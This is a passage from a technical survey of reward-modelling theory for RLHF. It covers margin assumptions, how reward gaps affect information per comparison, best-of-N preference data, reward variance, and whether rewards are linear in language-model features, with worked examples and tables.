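In best-of-N sampling, the reward model chooses only among the candidates the language model generates, so unsampled paraphrases don't matter. With four candidates, the expected lead in the uniform model is 0.2, and only about 4% of prompts have a lead below 0.01.

This answers the objection about the number of possible responses, but a uniform margin still fails because some prompts will have close candidates. Jiang and colleagues found that samples from one model tend to resemble each other, so real leads may be smaller than they would be with independent draws. In the study of personal memories, 18% of the comparisons were ties even though the researchers had selected pairs for their differences.

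A short list therefore makes the soft margin condition useful, with k = 1 and a small constant c. The theorem by Luo and colleagues fits best when the list is the same for every prompt, such as when a customer-service system picks from a menu of approved replies. Chen and Tan's theorem also applies if the prompts form a fixed, finite set and each has a single best reply. With many prompts, however, the smallest gap may be so small that the exponential rate begins only after an impractical number of comparisons.

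Restricting the list also changes what the guarantee covers. Regret now compares the chosen response with the best candidate on the list, so it can be zero even if all four candidates are poor.

### Tasks with checkable answers

A real gap is most plausible in tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. If a correct solution to a mathematics problem has reward 1 and an incorrect one has reward 0, the gap between any two solutions is either 0 or 1, however many ways there are to write them. These rewards satisfy the margin assumption of Ji and colleagues, which allows ties for best. They satisfy Chen and Tan's assumption only if all correct solutions count as a single response.

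Many prompts aren't like this. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify real chatbot queries, and it labeled 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817, about a quarter, as having a single valid answer. The sample contained only English queries of 15 to 200 characters, so it probably left out many longer coding and mathematics problems.

People's preferences also depend on more than correctness. In HelpSteer3, preference strength was distributed much the same way in science and coding as in general tasks. The coding guidelines listed comments and coding style as criteria alongside correctness, so two correct programs could have different rewards.

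Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, still found near-ties between coding models when people could see the results of running the code. In 41% of comparisons, the win rate was within ten percentage points of an even split, compared with 6 of 34 pairs of models (18%) in Chatbot Arena. But these win rates are averages over many prompts, so they don't show that the gaps on individual prompts are small. Two models can be even overall because each is clearly better on half the tasks.

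If a program can check the answers, developers can use its output as the reward and don't need human comparisons. The margin is more useful where experts can recognise a correct answer but no program can. Kong and Yang's theorem assumes bounded noise, so it suits this setting if the experts are reliable on every question they might be asked. If some questions are borderline even for experts, the theorem needs the weaker low-noise assumption that Kong and Yang mention.

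## Does a larger gap always make learning easier?

A larger gap in quality between two responses makes it easier to learn which is better, but harder to learn how much better. When the gap is large, nearly every labeller picks the better response, and a nearly unanimous vote gives little information about the gap's size. A reward model needs that information because it adds and subtracts estimated gaps to rank many pairs that nobody compared.

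### Information per comparison

Suppose a labeller picks the better of two responses with probability p = σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap between them and σ is the logistic function. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much one comparison reveals about Δ, is p(1 − p), which is also the slope of σ at Δ. With n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

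| Gap | p | p(1 − p) | Comparisons for a 0.1% chance of a wrong majority vote | Comparisons to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | – | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.249 | 3,800 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 40 | 510 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 5 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 3 | 15,000 |

For large gaps, each extra unit cuts the information by a factor of about 2.7. With a gap of 5, there is a 51% chance that 100 labellers all choose the same response, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite.

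This becomes a problem when the ranking is indirect. Let A, B and C have rewards of 6, 5 and 0. If labellers compare A with B, about 40 comparisons are enough to rank them reliably. If they only compare each with C, they choose A 99.75% of the time and B 99.33% of the time, and the developer needs roughly 10,000 comparisons to detect the difference between these rates. Chen and Tan's measure of hardness, H, rises only from 1 to 4. The rest of the increase in comparisons comes from their constant C, which depends on the range of rewards.

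### The constant γ

In the error bound for linear rewards, γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest difference in reward that the model allows. The bound is proportional to 1/γ, so the number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee grows as 1/γ². Raising the largest difference from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by about 870. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) write κ for 1/γ and point out that κ exceeds 22,000 when rewards range from −5 to 5.

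This is a worst-case value, the one that applies when every comparison is as uninformative as possible. If labellers mostly compare responses of similar quality, the data are far more informative than γ implies. A developer who collects labels during training can choose which pairs to compare, unlike one working with a fixed dataset.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this freedom in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. They argue that the exponential scaling in earlier work on online RLHF comes partly from comparing the current policy's responses with those of a weak opponent, such as the starting model. The current policy then wins nearly every time, even when its responses are far from the best. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, has three steps.

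1. Take the starting model as the opponent.
2. Train a policy to beat the opponent as often as possible, with a bonus that encourages it to try responses that might win.
3. Make the trained policy the new opponent and repeat, for about R rounds in total, where R is the range of the rewards.

If a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, then the gap in reward between it and the best response is at most 20R times the gap in their probabilities of beating the opponent, with no exponential factor. While the opponent is much worse than the best response, each round improves on it by at least a constant amount, so about R rounds are enough to produce a good opponent.

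The resulting bound on the number of comparisons is of order dR⁷/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the reward class. For R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, more than e^R (22,000) but less than e^(2R) (490 million), so the bound is certain to be an improvement only when the range R is large. The main theorem assumes that winning probabilities, rather than rewards, are linear in known features, though an appendix extends it to more general classes.

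Chen and colleagues tested the choice of opponent by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO, with a reward model replacing human labellers. When both responses came from the current policy, the average reward rose from −3.35 after the second round to −0.02 after the third. When one came from the starting model, it rose only from −4.09 to −2.63. (The printed table swaps the two third-round figures, but the discussion and the main results imply this order.) The win rates against the starting model were much closer, at 91% and 89%, because win rates near 100% can't differ much even when the rewards do.

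Other researchers have also reduced the dependence on κ. *GINOP*, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, picks the pair of responses with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference in their rewards. As it learns, both responses approach the best one, so the difference in their rewards shrinks and p(1 − p) approaches 0.25. The main term of its regret bound therefore doesn't contain κ. A lower-order term still does, and with κ above 22,000 that term could dominate for a long time. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a bound proportional to √κ.

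It is unclear whether the exponential factor can be removed without making regret grow faster with T. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives a regret bound that is polynomial in the other parameters but grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, this is T^(2/3) instead of the usual √T. The paper conjectures that some increase of this kind is inevitable. SE-POPO is not necessarily a counterexample, because its analysis lets β shrink towards zero, where the exponent approaches one half.

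### Margin and connectivity

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) capture both the benefits and the drawbacks of large gaps in one bound. They define the margin as the difference in reward between any two responses to a prompt, whether or not one of them is the best. They measure success by accuracy, the share of test pairs that the learned reward ranks correctly.

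Their second quantity, connectivity, measures how well the training pairs cover the test pairs. For two reward functions f and g in the class being fitted, they calculate

(mean squared disagreement about reward differences on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g across test responses, averaged over prompts).

Connectivity, λ, is the smallest value this ratio can take. If λ is close to zero, two functions can agree on almost all the training pairs and still rank test pairs differently. When each response has a separate reward, λ is proportional to the graph eigenvalue that Luo and colleagues use. With linear rewards, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the training data's covariance relative to the test data's.

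If rewards lie between −B and B and the class contains the true reward function, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

mean squared error in test margins ≤ constant × (complexity + M·√(log(2/δ)/n)) / (λ·c).

Here M = log(1 + e^(2B)), and c = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)), which is γ under another name. The complexity term measures how easily the class can fit random noise. Only an error of at least k can reverse a pair with margin k, so for every k > 0,

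accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − (bound on squared error)/k².

If we multiply every reward by 5, including those assigned by the functions in the class, and leave connectivity unchanged, k can also be five times larger. Then k² grows 25-fold and the complexity terms grow about fivefold. But if the rewards originally ranged from −1 to 1, c falls from 0.105 to 0.000045, a factor of about 2,300. Together, these changes make the term subtracted from accuracy more than 400 times larger. As with γ, this is a worst case.

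### Experiments on scaling the reward

Pukdee and colleagues tested these ideas with 16 artificial items that served as both prompts and responses. The true rewards came from a small neural network and lay between −1 and 1. In one experiment, they replaced each prompt's rewards with evenly spaced values in the same order, so that the rewards of any two responses differed by at least 0.125. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, especially on the pairs that had originally been closest, but the advantage shrank as the dataset grew. No margin exceeded 2, which kept p(1 − p) above 0.1, so the experiment shows the benefit of widening small margins but doesn't test the drawbacks of very large ones.

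To vary connectivity, they drew the rejected response with probability proportional to e^(αr), where r is its reward, and the chosen response with probability proportional to e^((α+1)r). A Bradley–Terry fit to such data recovers r for any α. Of the values they tried, α = −0.5 gave the highest connectivity, 3.97. At that value, the chosen responses are skewed towards high rewards exactly as much as the rejected ones are skewed towards low rewards. Connectivity fell to 0.033 at α = −16, where nearly all comparisons are between the worst responses, and to 0.006 at α = 16, where nearly all are between the best. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it wasn't always good when connectivity was high.

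They then multiplied the rewards by a factor β (here a scale factor, not the KL penalty). A larger β widens the margins but concentrates the chosen responses on a few options, which reduces connectivity. For each β, they compared drawing rejected responses uniformly with drawing them from a distribution optimised for connectivity. The optimised distribution raised connectivity at every β but improved accuracy only when β was large, because at small β the margins were too narrow for higher connectivity to help. At β = 0.1, for instance, no two rewards could differ by more than 0.2, so the better response would win at most 55% of comparisons.

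A test on real data gives weaker support. Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear rewards on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They evaluated all four rewards on UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model had labelled.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
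| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

Accuracy is higher on SHP than on the two safety datasets despite SHP's smaller margins, which fits the explanation based on connectivity. But accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF is no worse than on HH-RLHF, even though PKU-SafeRLHF has a smaller margin and lower connectivity. The margins are also estimates from the fitted model, not measurements of people's preferences. Taken literally, a margin of 10.8 would mean that people prefer the better response by odds of about 49,000 to 1, which is implausible given how often they disagree.

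### Margins from best-of-N data

The way developers build a dataset can widen its margins. They often draw N responses from a model, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst response or a random one from the same batch. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies what a reward model learns from these pairs.

Their analysis is simplest when the rejected response is a fresh draw from the model. Let F be a response's percentile, the probability that a random response is no better. If each individual response is rare, the best of N is N·F^(N−1) times as likely as a single draw to be that response. The Bradley–Terry fit recovers the logarithm of this ratio, so the learned margin between two responses is approximately

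(N − 1) × log(F/F′).

The ranking stays the same, but every margin grows roughly in proportion to N.

| N | Margin, 90th percentile over median | p(1 − p) | Margin, 99th percentile over 90th | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 8.8 | 0.00015 | 1.4 | 0.16 |

Increasing N from 2 to 16 makes it much easier to separate very good responses from good ones, but it also makes direct comparisons of good and mediocre responses almost useless for estimating how much better the good ones are.

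When the rejected response comes from the same batch, the better response wins every comparison, so no finite rewards fit perfectly. But if the reward class is bounded and convex, the fitted margins approach those of the simpler version as N grows.

Pukdee and colleagues argue that connectivity falls exponentially with N because the comparisons concentrate on a few responses, but their upper bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with N. To see why, suppose a prompt has many equally likely responses, each with a different reward. For very large N, every comparison pairs the top response with a random other one. All the responses are still connected through the top one, so connectivity falls only to half of what it would be for random pairs. The bigger problem is that the top response wins almost every time, so these comparisons provide little information about how the others rank. Connectivity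 does vanish if the rejected response is the worst of N, because the middling responses then stop appearing in the data.

Their practical advice is to use a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In simulations that used fresh draws as the rejected responses, a larger N worked better for small datasets. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

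On UltraFeedback prompts, larger N also helped most when there were few pairs, but smaller N never overtook it. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses (32,768 versus 16,384).

Whether the larger N saves labelling effort depends on how one counts it. A knockout tournament needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N responses, which is 15 for N = 16. Pukdee and colleagues put the number at about log₂N, but that is the number of rounds. Counted by comparisons, the first dataset would take about 31,000 human judgements and the second 8,192. Large N saves effort only if people can pick the best of 16 about as easily as the better of two, which may be true of images but is unlikely for long texts.

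The theory also assumes that the judge always identifies the best response. Human labellers make errors when the top responses in a batch are nearly tied, which happens more often as N grows. Best-of-N sampling therefore widens the margins a reward model learns but not the gaps people perceive.

A developer can also widen particular margins by changing which responses the model generates, because a margin in the formula depends on the share of responses that fall between the two being compared. For PKU-SafeRLHF, where the task is to distinguish harmful from acceptable answers, generating more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while generating more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

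### Spread across a policy's own responses

Even a perfect ranking can be a poor guide for training a language model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores across the responses that the current policy generates for a prompt. If the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately, policy-gradient training pushes on response y in proportion to

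π(y) × (reward of y − average reward).

When all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, this quantity is close to zero for each of them. It is also close to zero for an excellent response that the policy almost never produces, because π(y) is tiny.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3), so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this lower bound ten times larger. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can make it fast, provided it gives a much higher score to one good response. The second result assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, and both results assume exact gradients. The fast rates for the KL-regularised objective do not account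 for optimisation time, because they assume exact optimisation.

Reward variance, unlike the gap to the best response, depends on how often the policy produces each response. Suppose the best response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the policy produces the best one once in a million attempts. The gap is 1, but the variance is only 0.000001. Suppose instead that the policy produces two responses with rewards 1 and 0.999 a quarter of the time each, and otherwise produces responses with reward 0. The smallest gap is 0.001, but the variance is about 0.25. Training can therefore be slow even with a uniform margin, or fast even with near-ties at the top.

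In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B using six reward models on a common scale. A seventh, high-quality reward model served as the true reward. One of the six ranked every pair exactly as the true reward did but compressed the differences, giving a variance of 0.11. Training with this model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models, including one with a variance of 0.63 that ranked only 66% of the policy's own responses correctly.

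Across the six models, the increase in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Six models is a small sample, and the negative correlation is largely due to the compressed model, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to learn from. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where true reward can start to fall if the reward model is inaccurate.

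The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may give nearly equal scores to another's responses. This does not affect best-of-N sampling at deployment, where a perfectly accurate ranking is optimal however small the differences in score.

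## Are rewards linear in a language model's features?

Wide reward gaps between responses can't help a reward model if no setting of its weights would rank the responses correctly. Theorems that assume linear rewards require the model's features to be known and fixed in advance, and the true reward behind people's choices to be a weighted sum of those features. Researchers who make this assumption usually point out that reward models end in a linear layer, but a model can have a linear last layer without meeting either condition.

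### What a linear last layer does

Many reward models have a linear last layer by construction, including those in *HelpSteer2* (2024) and *Skywork-Reward* (2024).

DPO is an exception, because its implicit reward comes from token probabilities. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares this reward with an explicit one from a linear head. Both reward models can start from the same language model and be trained on the same comparisons with the same loss.

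Suppose the features are fixed and a developer takes one small training step on a single comparison. With a linear head, the reward of any other response, with feature vector φ̄, changes in proportion to

φ̄ · (φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)).

A response's reward rises if its features align better with those of the chosen response than with those of the rejected one, even if it shares no words with either. The change in the implicit reward also depends on the particular tokens, so training can lower the implicit reward of a response that means the same as the chosen one but uses different words.

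Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained two kinds of reward model, one with a linear head and one with an implicit reward, to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the linear head's accuracy was still 100%, while the implicit reward's was about 2%.

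They then trained six language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, updating all the weights. The linear head was usually more accurate on paraphrased and translated responses, but the implicit reward did as well or better on mathematics and code. The features evidently encode meaning in a form that a linear head can use. However, agreement is a much simpler property than quality, so the perfect score is weak evidence that people's preferences are linear in the features.

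### Freezing the features

Developers typically train the network beneath the linear layer too, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes, so the bounds for fixed features don't apply. Defining φ as the features at the end of training doesn't make them apply, because those features depend on the random errors in the labels.

A developer could satisfy the assumption by freezing the network and training only the head. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) reports the resulting loss in performance with 8,000 training examples. Of the three tests below, only the first resembles the training data.

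| Training method | Unified Feedback (%) | HHH Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| Whole network | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| Whole network, with regularised internal vectors | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

Training the whole network gained about four points on familiar data but lost about four on HHH Alignment. The paper attributes the loss to distortion of the pretrained features, and says full training can outperform the frozen version when there is plenty of data. Fixed features are therefore a reasonable choice for small datasets, although the best method in the table doesn't use them.

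*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) measures how training a reward model affects the accuracy of a linear head fitted to its features. The researchers trained Llama reward models on HelpSteer3 by several methods, froze the features and fitted a new linear head to each model's features. With a method that preserved more of the original features, the heads were 4.1 points more accurate on HelpSteer3 than with the plain method, and 4.9 points more accurate on an unseen dataset about helpfulness. On UltraFeedback the difference was only 0.9 points.

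*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defends linear rewards with a comparison on Anthropic's HH dataset. A linear model predicted 66% of the preferences correctly, compared with 62% for a fully trained GPT-2, although GPT-2 is a weak baseline.

### Four responses that a linear reward can't rank

Even with fixed features, the true reward may not be a weighted sum of them. Suppose readers want to see a response's conclusion exactly once, and two features record whether it appears at the start and whether it appears at the end. Stating the conclusion in one place then raises the reward only if it isn't also stated in the other, and a weighted sum of the two features can't represent that.

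| Response | Features | True reward | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Labellers compare all six pairs equally often. Adding an opening conclusion raises the reward by 1 if the response has no closing conclusion and lowers it by 1 if it has one. These effects cancel in the fit, so the opening conclusion gets zero weight, and by symmetry so does the closing one. The fitted model therefore scores all the responses equally, and the developer can only choose at random, which loses 0.5 in reward on average.

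With a finite sample, the fitted weights will differ slightly from zero, but they are as likely to favour response 1 or 4 as response 2 or 3. Expected regret is therefore 0.5 for every n, so more data don't help. A margin doesn't help either, since the two good responses already have rewards 1 higher than the others. Pessimism doesn't help because the data cover all four responses equally well.

Adding a third feature, the product of the first two, fixes the problem. The true reward then equals the first feature plus the second minus twice the product, and the usual guarantees apply again.

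Some departures from linearity are harmless. If the four rewards were 0, 1, 1 and 1.5, the best linear fit would give about 0, 0.74, 0.74 and 1.49. The fit underestimates the middle two rewards, but response 4 still comes first. A margin can therefore compensate for moderate nonlinearity, just as it does for small estimation errors.

Any reward on a finite set of responses is linear if each response has its own feature, so the question is whether a particular language model's few thousand features are enough. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) assume a linear true reward in their theory of best-of-N sampling. They call this "partially justified" because many reward models are linear layers on top of language models, and add that their setting isn't meant to be realistic. The use of linear layers is weak evidence that what people want is linear in these features, since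 developers would probably use them even if it weren't.

Prediction accuracy doesn't settle whether rewards are linear in a model's features, because preference labels are noisy. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a linear function of a model's internal states picked the preferred reply about 61% of the time on 8,000 held-out pairs. If every pair had a reward gap of 1, even the true reward would predict only 73% of the labels. A more direct test would compare linear and nonlinear heads on the same frozen features, with enough data to train both well.

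### How RLHF and DPO fail differently

The effect of a wrong reward class depends on how the developer trains the policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare RLHF with DPO, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measure success by the KL-regularised objective.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimal policy? | Result |
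|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | The methods tie if the two classes are equivalent; otherwise either can win |

In the four-response example, suppose the reference model gives each response equal probability and the KL penalty has strength 1. RLHF with the two original features learns a reward of zero for every response, so it leaves the policy unchanged, with an average reward of 0.5. If DPO can adjust each response's probability separately, it gives responses 2 and 3 a combined probability of 73%, for an average reward of 0.73. But if the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the same two features, DPO also learns zero weights and gets the same average reward as RLHF.

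In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) study linear rewards and log-linear policies. They find that when the true reward isn't linear, the bound for RLHF gains a constant error, while a developer can control the extra error for DPO by tuning the strength of the KL penalty. Tuning doesn't always work, though. In the example, DPO with the two original features learns zero weights at every strength.

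Shi and colleagues argue that in practice the policy is more likely to be misspecified than the reward model. A policy writes one token at a time, so its probability for the first token has to reflect an average over the rewards of all possible continuations. Even if the reward is linear, the logarithm of that average need not be linear.

They also compare how much data the methods need when both classes are correct. In a task with two tokens, the part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model fitted with a penalty on large weights has an error of order √(k·log d/n), while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. Because d/n shrinks faster as n grows, these bounds favour RLHF only below about 200,000 comparisons when d = 4,096 and k = 10, ignoring constants. Restricting the number of non-zero weights directly reduces the reward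 model's error to order k·log d/n, which is smaller than DPO's bound at every sample size, but this method is hard to compute.

Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, with another GPT-2 Large model supplying the true reward. They weakened the reward model by training only its head and last block, and the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak, as the theory predicts. These results show the effects of misspecification, but they don't measure how far human preferences depart from linearity, because the true reward came from a similar network.

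### One linear reward for many people

Linear rewards can fail even if every labeller's own reward is linear. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) treat reward modelling as a kind of vote in which each labeller ranks responses using personal weights. They ask whether the fitted reward satisfies two conditions.

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the fitted reward ranks it higher.
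- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted reward gives the same ranking.

They prove that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can violate both. Their proof starts from responses with the same features as P, Q and R in this simplified version.

| Response | Features | Reward for 60% of labellers | Reward for 40% of labellers | Fitted reward |
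|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 4 | −1.5 | 0.54 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 3 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| T | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |

The first group has weights (1, 2) and the second has weights (−1, 0.5). Labellers compare only P, Q and R, and each always picks the response with the higher reward under their own group's weights. The best Bradley–Terry fit has weights of about (0.27, 0), so it ranks T above S, although both groups prefer S.

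The average of the two groups' rewards is linear, with weights (0.2, 1.4), and it ranks S above T. The fit goes wrong because 60% of labellers prefer P to Q, Q to R and P to R, and no Bradley–Terry model gives 60% for all three pairs. In this version, enough direct comparisons of S with T would correct the mistake. Ge and colleagues add more responses so that the failure persists even when labellers compare every pair equally often.

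Linearity is part of the cause, because with unrestricted rewards and equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that always places one response above another when everyone prefers it. The loss matters too, since a different rule constructed by Ge and colleagues satisfies both conditions with a linear reward. This rule builds the ranking from the top down, favouring responses that win many majority contests, and checks at each step that some linear reward can produce the ranking so far.

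That rule requires a linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, but such a reward may not exist. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses whose only feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature but can't produce the other four rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a separate correction to each response's reward and find the smallest total correction that satisfies the conditions.

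A new response has no such correction, so a developer can deploy only the linear part. A version of the method adapted to make that part violate fewer preferences produced 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit on a dataset of real judgements.

### Adding features

Adding features can reduce the error and never makes the best achievable fit worse. In the four-response example, one extra feature removes the error entirely, but the developer has to know which feature to add. A vector of length 4,096 has about 8.4 million products of two different features, and including them all would multiply d, and with it the number of comparisons needed, by about 2,000.

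A larger language model may supply better features without this drawback. *HelpSteer2* trained reward models on the same 10,000 pairs with base models of 70 billion and 340 billion parameters, and the larger one topped the main leaderboard of RewardBench, a test of reward models, at 92.0%. This suggests that larger models help, though it doesn't show that the true reward is linear in their features.

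Richer features don't solve the voting problem either. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that Pareto optimality and majority consistency can still fail when rewards are polynomials of bounded degree. Balanced comparisons restore Pareto optimality but not majority consistency.

### Errors that cancel in comparisons

Another reply is that the linear model has to describe only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If the true reward equals a linear reward plus some function of the prompt, that function cancels in comparisons.

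Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study when this cancellation helps. They assume the developer has numerical ratings of several responses to each prompt, and they compare fitting the ratings directly with fitting the differences between ratings on the same prompt. Suppose raters give every answer to a hard question a low score, and answers to hard questions also tend to be long. A direct linear fit may then attribute the low scores to length, whereas taking differences removes the effect of the question.

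For linear models, the error bound for direct fitting contains the mean squared error of the best linear approximation, which more data can't reduce. The bound for differences has no such term, and its main term is of order σ²d′/N, where σ² is the noise in the ratings, d′ is the number of directions in which features vary within a prompt, and N is the total number of ratings.

Taking differences can also waste information. Suppose the reward is exactly a weight times a single feature, which equals 2 for 1% of responses and 1 for the rest. Every rating then helps a direct fit estimate the weight, but a difference helps only if the pair contains one response of each kind, which happens about 2% of the time. Taking differences therefore removes a bias but can increase the variance. The better method depends on how large the prompt's effect is and how the features vary. A developer using human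 comparisons can't choose between the methods, because the data contain only differences.

Lee and colleagues tested the methods on frozen 3,072-dimensional features from a Llama model, using ratings from three existing reward models. They trained on 800 prompts and measured regret on 200 others. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, fitting differences gave significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 10% to 24%. Human feedback rarely includes so many ratings per prompt, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether human rewards fit their assumption.

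The cancellation doesn't help in the four-response example, where all the responses answer the same prompt. The error there lies in how two features combine.

### Responses unlike the data

Both replies assume fixed features, so neither covers a network whose features change during training. They are also of little help with responses unlike those in the data. Suppose labellers compare only responses 1, 2 and 3 from the four-response example. A linear reward with weights (1, 1) fits these comparisons perfectly but predicts a reward of 2 for response 4, whose true reward is 0.

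Pessimism doesn't prevent this mistake when the model has only the two original features. The comparisons vary in both, so the coverage penalty on response 4 shrinks as data accumulate, and with enough data the method picks that response and loses 1. Pessimism works if the model also includes the product of the two features. The product is zero for all three compared responses, so the data contain no information about its weight. The penalty on response 4 therefore stays large, and the method doesn't pick that response.

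Yu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity with a small network instead of a linear coverage term. They train the network to reproduce the reward model's internal vectors on typical responses. When its error on a new response is large, they treat the response as unfamiliar and lower its reward. They call this penalty "caution" and test it on mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500) and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the best accuracy at any N, the number of responses to choose from, and then the accuracy at N = 512.

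| Test | Reward model alone (%) | Reward model with caution (%) | Caution alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it. Part of the benefit may come from formatting, since Yu and colleagues found that caution favoured answers in the expected format.

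In the experiments, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew. The linear theory doesn't reproduce the fall. It assumes that the true and learned rewards are both linear and that the features follow a normal distribution. The expected true reward of the chosen response is then ρ·s·M, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards, s is the standard deviation of the true reward and M is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Since M increases with N, the expected reward keeps rising whenever ρ is positive. The fall must therefore come from something outside the theory. For instance, the reward model's errors may be nonlinear, or the features may take extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution.
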